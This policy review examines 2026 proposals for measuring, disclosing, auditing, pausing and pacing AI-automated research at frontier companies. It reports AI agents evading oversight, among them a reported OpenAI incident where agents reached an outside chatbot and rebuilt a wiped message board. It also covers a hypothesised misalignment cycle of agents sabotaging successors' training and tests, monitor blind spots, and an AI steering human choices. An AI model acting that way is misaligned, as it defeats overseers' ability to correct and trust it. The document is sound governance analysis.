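GovAI's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Many of them concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more code and experiments for people to check, and because people who no longer do the work themselves become worse at spotting errors. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can watch them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept.

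One metric is the share of AI-produced work that proves defective, split by how closely people reviewed it. Suppose a company accepts 1,000 AI-written code changes in a quarter. People review 900 of them, and 1% of those later prove faulty. Nobody reviews the other 100, and 5% of those prove faulty. That makes 14 faulty changes. If people review only 500 of 1,000 changes the next quarter and the rates stay the same, the total rises to 30. The share of code written by AI has not changed, so a report that gave only that share would not show the increase.

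Chan and colleagues also rate how sensitive each metric would be for a company to share. The table gives their ratings for seven of the 14.

| Metric | What it would show | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Whether AI could do more of the research | Low |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps | Where researchers think AI saves time | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people have moved from doing research to checking AI's work | Low to moderate |
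| Tests with an AI told to sabotage research | Whether the company's safeguards would catch it | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Whether errors get past review | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Moderate to high |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still decide on matters such as large training runs | High |

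Companies already publish test scores and staff estimates, which have the lowest ratings. The metrics that reveal the most about oversight failures are generally more sensitive, so voluntary reporting will tend to favour good news. This is a strong argument for making some reports compulsory.

Counts of AI activity also become less informative as automation advances. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who think officials will soon learn very little from such measures. Their example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced text that would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Reporting a larger number of agents would be more impressive, but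 would not show whether anyone could check their work.

A common objection to compulsory metrics is that companies will game them. A company could train its models on the test questions, or publish only their good results. To protect their reputations, staff might play down AI's part in an important decision. Another problem with test scores is that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues found.

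Chan and colleagues reply that several metrics together can make up for one another's weaknesses. For instance, they would worry if AI's role in high-stakes decisions grew while defects in its work also increased. This reply is convincing for honest errors and crude gaming of a single number, but less so when a company supplies all the numbers itself, because the company could adjust several at once. Nobody has yet tried the full set of metrics at several companies, so its resistance to gaming is untested.

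### Which models should a report cover?

Charnock and colleagues at MATS Research want reports to cover every model that does "privileged" work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data, or maintaining the systems that train and run models. Earlier papers defined internal deployment as the use of models that only the developer can access. Charnock and colleagues reject that definition because a model sold to the public can also help build its successor. Under the earlier definition, a company could end its duty to report on a model by releasing it, even if the model kept doing the same work inside the company.

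One framework has 15 sample questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It would start with one question from each category, chosen because the answers would be valuable and providing them would put little burden on companies.

| Category | Priority question | Risk of answering questions in this category | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? | Competitors learn about research strategy or a new training run | Tell regulators first and publish after a short delay |
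| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Competitors learn where AI fits into the work; the company may look careless | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade them | Publish an outline and send details securely |
| Governance | What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and how will it respond? | Readers learn of weak internal procedures | Let outsiders review the details confidentially |

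Only the question about usage requires a number. A company could answer the question about safeguards fully and accurately by listing safeguards that do not work. The longer list includes a question about how the company has stress-tested its safeguards, for example by trying to make a model fool its monitors. That question is not on the priority list, but the answer would better show whether the safeguards are reliable.

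Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to verify without access to the models and systems they describe, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would remain on record and could be held against them later. This deters companies only if someone eventually discovers that the statement was false, and outsiders are least likely to discover this when it concerns internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues also warn that companies might treat any list of questions as the most they need to disclose.

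### Handoff of work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues of Apollo Research want governments to track three parts of the handoff of AI research to agents: the work, its review and the decisions. The handoff is complete when agents develop their successors and no person directs, reviews or authorises anything.

Companies have handed more of the work of AI research to AI than of the review or the decisions. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and agents at AI companies also generate and filter training data. Companies have handed over much of the review too. OpenAI's reports imply that its monitoring passed on between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions for review, and people at Anthropic read an even smaller share of transcripts. People still make most of the important decisions.

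Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to delegate the remaining human steps as well, because those steps increasingly limit the pace of the work, as Amdahl's law implies. Anthropic has reported that around 80% of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for a person, so the sessions would take about a fifth as long without that waiting. Competition between companies increases the pressure to remove the human steps.

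The danger they describe is a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with harmful goals could influence how its successor is trained and sabotage the tests that would have exposed the successor's faults. Standard tests have already failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. An agent needs only enough access to the research to start this cycle, so the danger does not depend on recursive self-improvement (RSI) or an intelligence explosion. Pistillo and colleagues say that companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, but company targets are weak evidence of when it will happen.

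To measure the handoff of review, companies would plant flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already runs a similar test by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but no company has published such a test of the people who check what the monitors flag. Anthropic has written that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step.

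Read literally, the measure counts a planted flaw as missed only if it gets past both the monitors and the people. People at Anthropic read very few of the transcripts that its monitors flag, so a monitor could flag a flaw that no person ever saw, and the flaw would not count as missed. A regulator should count a flaw as caught only if a person or an automatic block stopped it. Even then, the results would probably be too favourable, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

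A second measure is the time between an agent's action and an adequate response by people. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reporting only the detection time would have made the response look fast.

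Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in this delay could alert a government that a company's reviewers are overwhelmed. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers could handle only 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. The real delay might be much shorter, because a company could move staff to the task or handle related flags together. But no company has shown how quickly its reviewers could work in an emergency.

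The proposal separates decisions about what to research from decisions to authorise steps that would be hard to undo. For the choice of research, companies would report the automation level of each type of task and whether AI leads every task in any line of research. Anthropic's overall figure of 26% leaves this unclear, because it could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or all the tasks in a quarter of the projects. In the second case, some research could already be running with people only supervising. Companies would also report how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking anyone.

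Companies would list the decisions that only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run, using a model internally or weakening the monitoring of agents, and report every case in which an agent made such a decision anyway. Human approval is not enough if the person simply accepts what an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. The proposal would therefore have companies add deliberately bad recommendations to the process and report how many of them the reviewers reject.

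### Who should see the reports?

Most of the proposals combine public information with confidential reports, but they balance the two differently. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report several sensitive metrics to governments confidentially, including AI's part in high-stakes decisions and its attempts to subvert research. Outside researchers could estimate less sensitive metrics, such as the number of AI researchers at each company, from public sources. Charnock and colleagues want companies to publish a summary and give a fuller version to regulators or independent evaluators. Pistillo and colleagues write mainly for governments, which would receive the information directly, through legally required public reports, or both. They want a US body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force and write a common standard quickly.

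In its proposal for better informing people about the risk that frontier AI development leads to a loss of control, METR puts the public first. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a separate essay by a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, gives a reason for this emphasis. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but a high score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk mainly of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims when there are no agreed standards to check them against. If the evidence stays confidential, researchers outside the small group with access cannot help develop those standards.

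Companies object that publication would give away trade secrets. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is tiered access, in which independent evaluators see the sensitive material and the public receives their conclusions and some of the evidence.

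Tiered access is a convincing way to protect secrets, and companies have already used it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. The public learned less from the November assessment of Anthropic's research, because the company redacted most of the key evidence. How much the public learns therefore depends on the terms of each arrangement.

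METR's redaction statements suggest that any company or evaluator that withholds information from such a report should say what kind of information it is and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR had the right to do this in its review of Anthropic's August risk report. Readers knew how much they were taking on trust, though they still could not check the hidden evidence.

The proposals are weaker on who decides what counts as sensitive. Charnock and colleagues would let companies decide until the risks of disclosure are clearer. But a company may want to hide a fact because it is embarrassing, and a weak safeguard can be both embarrassing and dangerous to describe. Confidential review might make companies more open with evaluators, but it also spares companies the public criticism that might lead them to fix problems. A regulator could instead list the items that must always be public,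 such as which decisions are reserved for people, and make companies justify redacting anything else.

Another objection is that disclosure might make competitors go faster. If one company reported that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, others might feel they had to do the same. This is a good reason to keep detailed figures on computing power confidential, but not to hide how many planted flaws reviewers miss or how long they take to stop an agent, since neither figure would help a competitor speed up its research. Companies also publicise their progress when it suits them, as OpenAI did with its research intern.

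Rounded figures and averages could give the public some information without exposing any one company's plans. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could combine the figures for the whole industry. But an average may protect very little when only a few companies report. If there are only two, each can use its own figure to work out the other's. An average can also hide the company that most needs attention. If three companies report 2, 3 and 40 attempts by AI to subvert their research, the public would see only the average of 15.

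Rounding a figure near a threshold can mislead readers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" without disclosing that its indicator was 1.97. A range such as "1.5 to 2.5 times" would have kept the exact figure private while showing that the company might have reached the threshold. Rounded ranges are therefore promising, but regulators would have to set them in advance so that companies could not choose the most flattering one.

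### When should companies report?

Reports tied to a model's release can miss research that never leads to a release. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. A fixed date is easy to enforce, and 90 days is close to the three-month interval California already uses for its confidential summaries. The early reports can catch sudden changes between dates, but only if the company notices a change and admits that it is significant.

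The IAPS template, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, has a more precise trigger, requiring a company to update its report whenever a change invalidates its published safety case, the structured argument that its use of a model is safe. Suppose a company argues that an agent is safe because it cannot turn off its own monitor. If a new model can, the argument fails and the company would have to update its report. The report's length would depend on how much capability or risk had increased, so a company whose models had barely changed could mostly confirm its earlier argument.

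This would reduce paperwork, but it leaves an important judgement to the company. Charnock and colleagues add that companies should report any new privileged use, even if they believe the old safety case covers it. This is sensible because a company can more easily dispute whether a risk has grown than whether it has started using agents to generate training data. They also admit that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports. A fixed deadline combined with a few factual triggers would be harder to avoid than either alone.

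Delaying publication works well for protecting information that soon loses its commercial value, such as the existence of a model about to go on sale. It works much less well for measures of automation. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. With a six-month delay, the public would have seen the February figure in August and concluded that AI was leading almost none of the work. Regulators would need the current figure even if the public had to wait.

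Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a procedure. Later reports could reuse material the company already prepares for regulators or model releases. That is plausible for descriptions of safeguards, but tests with planted flaws would need continuing work. Nobody has published a good estimate of the cost.

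### How Anthropic's disclosure compares

Anthropic's measurements of September 2026 are a useful test of these lists because they cover automation, oversight and computing power. The table compares them with nine items from the proposals. Anthropic published its figures voluntarily and before Apollo Research's report, so a gap does not mean it broke a promise.

| Item | Who proposes it | What Anthropic disclosed | Result |
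|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for internal models | Charnock and colleagues | Two monitoring systems, with the number of actions blocked and transcripts flagged | Answered for its most-used internal platform |
| Automation level of each type of task | Pistillo and colleagues | Shares for the research as a whole | Partly answered |
| Division of computing power | Chan and colleagues | Safety research's share during one week | Partly answered |
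| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Chan and colleagues | More than 20,000 blocked actions in a month, without a count of deliberate attempts | Partly answered |
| Human review of changes to the training process | Charnock and colleagues | The number of flagged transcripts that people read, which is a different kind of review | Partly answered at most |
| Time taken to review and fix a problem | Pistillo and colleagues | In another document, that people almost always review transcripts within a week | Partly answered elsewhere; time to a fix missing |
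| Lines of research in which AI leads every task | Pistillo and colleagues | Overall shares, which cannot reveal them | Left out |
| Planted flaws that get past monitors and people | Pistillo and colleagues | No miss rate | Left out |
| Decisions that only people may make | Pistillo and colleagues | In another document, that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" | Left out; the decisions are not named |

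Anthropic reports much more about how much its agents do and how much its monitors process than about whether its oversight works. Its statement that monitors cover all agent activity applies only to its most-used internal platform, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. Full coverage of that platform would not reveal two other problems they note. Monitors can share blind spots with the agents they watch, and Anthropic has acknowledged "simple ways to disable monitoring".

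Some reporting gaps would be easy to close. Anthropic has already sorted its research tasks into hundreds of categories and rated them, so it could publish automation levels for broad groups of tasks without measuring anything new. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring similar reports, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Measuring a miss rate would take more work, because someone would have to design realistic flaws and hide from reviewers which ones were planted. Listing the decisions reserved for people would require no new data, but Anthropic's leaders would have to commit to limits that outsiders could hold them to.

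## Who could inspect this research and order it to stop?

A company could file every report these proposals call for and still mislead its readers, so outsiders also need to check the reports and act on what they find. Designs for outside inspection differ in who chooses the inspectors, who pays them, what they can see, and who can halt the work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but these evaluators cannot make it stop any of its work. Some newer proposals would give an outsider the power to do so.

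### Third-party audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for auditing AI companies. Private auditors, some of them non-profits, would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security. They would also judge its conduct against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. An audit would cover the whole company, including models it never releases and how its leaders make safety decisions.

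The plan lists four kinds of risk for auditors to examine: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The list does not include faster research, so an auditor who kept to it would look for agents that sabotage research but might never check whether agents had doubled its pace.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Suppose a company claims that people approve every change to the way it trains models. At AAL-1, the best that current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more internal material and could check the claim against approval records and staff interviews. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor rule out that the company had faked the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend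 AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. They do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet, so for now audits are more likely to catch careless claims than determined deception.

Findings would also expire when the practices they describe change. If an audit found that people approve every large training run, and a week later the company let AI agents approve them, the finding would lapse then, not at the next audit. Automated checks would monitor whatever changes quickly, and a serious incident would trigger a new review.

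The plan also calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. This body could take away an auditor's accreditation, but it would have no power over the AI company being audited. Several of the plan's 48 authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would have more work if governments adopted the plan.

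### Ball's case for private auditors

One of the 48, Dean Ball, made a separate case for private auditors in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in February 2026. His model is the financial audit, which combines private work with public supervision, so no government official has to go through every company's books. A company prepares its accounts, and a private firm checks them against accounting principles. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes those principles, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board.

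In Ball's version for AI, private organisations would first check whether companies follow their published safety policies. They would report publicly and privately, help develop technical standards, and advise the government on what automated research means for jobs and national security. Ball wants federal agencies to supervise the organisations because these questions concern the whole country. He prefers private inspectors to officials because governments struggle to recruit experts and buy technology.

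The arrangement could start without a new law. An insurer might agree to cover some of a company's legal liability only if the company passed verification. A company that failed would have to pay for lawsuits itself, which could persuade it to change a dangerous practice. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might accept that risk. Insurance against lawsuits also gives a company no reason to avoid a danger for which nobody could sue.

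Accountants also have the advantage of checking profits against rules their profession has refined for decades, whereas AI inspectors have no agreed measure of how fast research is moving. Ball accepts that AI verification would almost certainly differ from accounting. Even with settled rules, private auditors failed to stop the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and Congress responded by creating the accounting oversight board in 2002. Ball also warns of empty box-ticking. He discloses that he advises an auditing institute without pay and holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

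### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

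Anthropic has partly kept its promise. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic said that a METR team had started work under the new terms. It also named SecureBio, a non-profit, as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

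EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member METR team has company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), states that the team's access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

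These terms are better for readers than those of METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything not already public. How much better depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories, since an explanation of why research has sped up could easily touch on the models' architecture.

Under the older terms, a few employees of METR, a private non-profit, have seen evidence that a committee of elected representatives still cannot obtain. On 27 November the chair of the House of Commons business committee, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

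Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison describes the evaluators' access better than their authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, and the law entitles them to see the bank's records. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic also acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

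### Decisions with a name attached

An inspector with full access may still find that nobody clearly made a particular decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give away control of AI one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. They want companies to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no, and who is accountable for approvals? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

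A satisfactory answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop the research that the company has either used or tested under independent observation. An admission that it has done neither is also acceptable. Most of what safety frameworks now offer would not meet this standard, since a phrase such as "internal governance bodies" does not identify anyone.

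Each company would publish a map of who holds which power and keep a register of its important decisions, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. Suppose a safety researcher objects to a plan to drop some tests from a training run, and the head of research overrules them. The entry would record who supplied the evidence, what the objection was, who decided, whether the company could still reverse the decision and, later, what happened. An outside supervisor would read all of it. The public would see a summary that named the head of research but not the researcher, so that junior staff could object safely. The company would have to write the entry before it acted, because an objection recorded afterwards could not have changed anything.

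Under the plan, a company first publishes this information on its own, then signs a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop its work. Finally, a law makes the arrangement binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for the first step now. They examined fifty older safeguards, such as the football referee and the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line. Almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

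However, a list of established safeguards does not show how many first steps failed to produce one. Anthropic's pledge to pause was also adopted by one company alone, and the company later abandoned it. Publishing a register would cost much less than pausing and would not reveal how capable the company's models are, so it has a better chance of lasting. Moving from a register to outside power to stop the research is harder, because a company that gains goodwill by publishing has little reason to give an outsider that power.

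### A panel outside the company

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, proposed a more complete structure in December 2026. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) describes it as a way to keep people in control if recursive self-improvement (RSI) arrives before countries agree on a moratorium.

Before AI starts a research project, human researchers would sort its expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work could go ahead at full speed, but anything harder to reverse would need a written case and a person's approval. For example, agents could rerun a failed test without asking but would need permission to change the tests used to judge the next model. A person would always have to approve the creation of a successor, however routine the work that led to it.

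An external review panel would oversee the company, and a new government body would oversee the panel. The panel could go to that body without consulting the company's board. If a monitoring system froze a research run, only a member of the panel could allow the run to continue.

The designers tested the structure on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems had done in real experiments. It stopped three of them before they took effect. This is a modest result for a test the designers ran themselves, and five cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Because the incidents all came from the behaviour of AI systems, the exercise also gives little evidence of whether the panel would resist a company that badly wanted a freeze lifted.

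The tiers depend on someone deciding where routine development ends and self-improvement begins. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, is working on this question with the Future of Life Institute. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced the project in August, with a grant of $875,000. According to IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is still no consensus on which signs should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. The project aims to define these thresholds, work out who should respond when a system crosses one, and write guidance with developers and government bodies.

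The project has so far produced the opening article of a series. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish ordinary AI development from true RSI and which arrangements of AI systems need stronger safeguards. The project has not yet published its guidance, so an inspector could not use its work to decide when to intervene.

The table compares the designs on three of the four points.

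| Design | Who appoints or oversees the inspector | What the inspector sees | Who can halt the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic appoints | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Anthropic |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company appoints; an "auditor of auditors" oversees | Confidential records, models and staff, depending on the assurance level | The company |
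| Ball's private auditors | The company appoints, perhaps because an insurer insists; federal agencies oversee | Evidence on whether the company keeps its published promises | The company, though an insurer could refuse cover |
| *Who Can Say No?* | The company accepts a supervisor by contract; later, the law requires one | The full register of decisions | The supervisor |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | A new government body oversees the panel | A record of the AI's actions, with a copy outside the company | Monitoring systems freeze a run; only the panel can release it |

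### Who pays the inspector

The greatest weakness of private inspection is that auditors paid by the companies they inspect have a reason to be lenient, or at least to avoid a reputation for being difficult. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies could not shop for a favourable one, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

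Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR mostly meets the financial test. It took no payment for its November assessment, though it accepted free use of AI models. It does less well on the operational test, because its team uses Anthropic's laptops and offices and needs Anthropic's permission to be there.

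Personal ties are a further concern. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. Salvaggio also says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. These ties do not show that METR's findings are biased, and its public criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is evidence of some independence. But the public has to rely on METR's integrity, because no rule would protect an evaluator from losing access if it criticised a company.

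Accenture's position could be harder. If it invests $1 billion in evaluating AI companies and Anthropic is one of its main clients, a damning report could put much of that investment at risk. The two companies' planned spending averages at least $400 million a year, while IST's whole grant is less than $1 million. An AI company and its business partner would therefore provide most of the new money for inspection in these plans.

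A compulsory levy would weaken this dependence. Every frontier company would pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the inspectors and pay them from it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, works in a similar way, getting most of its money from mandatory bank fees. A bank cannot cut off an examiner's salary because it dislikes a report. None of the arrangements at Anthropic offers this protection.

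### Too few inspectors

Anthropic has about 30,000 agents active at once, or about 5,000 for each of its six METR evaluators. The evaluators have to choose a few questions, such as whether the monitors work or who approves large training runs, and leave the rest.

More ambitious designs need more people. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants outside auditors as well as the review panel and the government body. Its structure would also need internal auditors and a team inside each company to handle urgent cases. All of these groups would recruit from the same small pool of people that the companies already hire from.

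Independence rules would shrink that pool further. A one-year waiting period would exclude a researcher who had just left a frontier company, even though they might know better than anyone where the company's records are misleading. A shorter wait, or a ban only on inspecting the former employer, would lose less expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could form consortia, so that no single organisation would need experts in everything.

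Ball expects AI to do much of the inspecting and doubts that any organisation could manage without it. This would save labour, but the best models come from the companies under inspection. METR relied on Anthropic's models in its November assessment. A flaw that Claude shares with the agents it helps to inspect could go unnoticed, so inspectors should at least repeat important analyses with another company's model. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests let a second team check the first team's result without starting from scratch.

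### When review is slower than the work

Even a well-staffed inspectorate could struggle to keep up. ai-monitor's German blog *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute told Prime Minister Burnham, in a letter published on 29 November, that controls are not keeping up with companies' use of AI to develop new models. The blog adds that OpenAI has for the first time rated a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for self-improvement.

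The OpenAI incident of 2026 shows how far people's understanding can lag behind what AI agents do. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the agents' message board, which people had taken about two months to understand. The agents made a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

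People may also approve work they no longer understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a description of development in which hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people "monitor by exception". Nothing at that stage tests whether anyone understands the results. Audits of understanding would address this gap. An inspector could ask the person who approved a training change to explain what it does and what would show that it had gone wrong. If the person could not, their approval would offer little protection.

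Rosenbacke and colleagues would require each company to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a company finishes a new internal model every 60 days, and an outside team needs 45 days to check each one. The team can keep up. But if faster research cuts the building time to 30 days, the company produces six models in 180 days, while the team can check only four. The company would finish the second model, with help from the first, 15 days before the team could report on the first. By then, any flaw the team found might already have spread.

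Under most forms of auditing, the company can carry on while the inspectors work, so the public bears the risk of a slow review. If each successor must be approved before the company can proceed, a slow review delays the company instead. In the example, each review team could clear at most one new model every 45 days. The company would lose part of its speedup, and it would have a strong reason to pay for more reviewers or press the existing ones to hurry. Approval therefore works only if reviewers can refuse without harming their careers and someone checks how often they do.

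A limit set in advance could reduce that pressure. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by a fixed amount, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. An AI company could similarly commit not to start a successor system while checking a system takes longer than building one. It could cheat by making the checks less thorough, so an outsider would have to define what counts as a check.

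### The power to stop

Inspectors who can't order research to stop can still have influence. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report reached the public, and a company about to sell shares has reason to care about its reputation. But publicity works slowly and depends on someone paying attention. An evaluator who discovers that agents are corrupting the training of a new model needs the company to act within the week, without waiting for press coverage. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. If Anthropic refused to act, METR could publish its concerns but might lose its access to the company.

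A contract could give a supervisor more power, as in the second step of *Who Can Say No?*. But if the company could cancel the contract with a month's notice, it could remove the supervisor before a long dispute ended. If the company ignored an order to stop, the supervisor would have to go to court, and the research could continue until a judge ruled. A law could set penalties for ignoring an order and prevent the company from dismissing whoever gave it.

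The structure from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience avoids some of this delay because work stops before anyone argues the case. But it also depends the most on political agreement, since companies would have to accept, or governments impose, a panel that can keep a research run frozen against the board's wishes. The FRONTIER Act would instead give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, but only for imminent catastrophic risks.

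Anyone with the power to stop research could also misuse it. A panel that the public blamed for every disaster, but never for delayed cures, would tend to stop too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues see a related danger in judging people by results alone, which can lead a surgeon to refuse the sickest patients to keep the death rate down. They want reviewers to ask whether a decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and the same test could apply to a panel's decision to stop research. Narrow orders would also limit the harm. Freezing one training run for a week costs a company much less than closing its research department, so a panel might be more willing to order a freeze when the evidence is incomplete.

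Companies could practice halting research before any law requires it. Anthropic could let its embedded evaluators choose a harmless research run, order it to halt without warning, and publish how long the agents took to stop.

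## Could companies and governments agree to slow it down?

An order halting one company's research does not stop its competitors. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop the most capable AI. It would bind several companies at once, by agreement or by rule. In 2026, executives and staff at leading AI companies publicly backed the idea, but by early December they had not settled what to limit or who would judge violations.

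### The calls of 2026

In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". This offer doesn't commit Anthropic to anything until someone develops a way to check that the others have slowed down or paused. The company promised to help research ways to do this.

In July, AI company employees asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached at least 1,171. The ABC7 Los Angeles headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), went further than the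 statement, which asks only for the ability to slow down. That limited request may explain why Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic could both sign the statement.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the July escape at OpenAI had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one, because the models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

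Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would let embedded evaluators in, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check the other. Companies would keep training models throughout, but would spend long enough on each one to make it safe and let outsiders confirm that it is.

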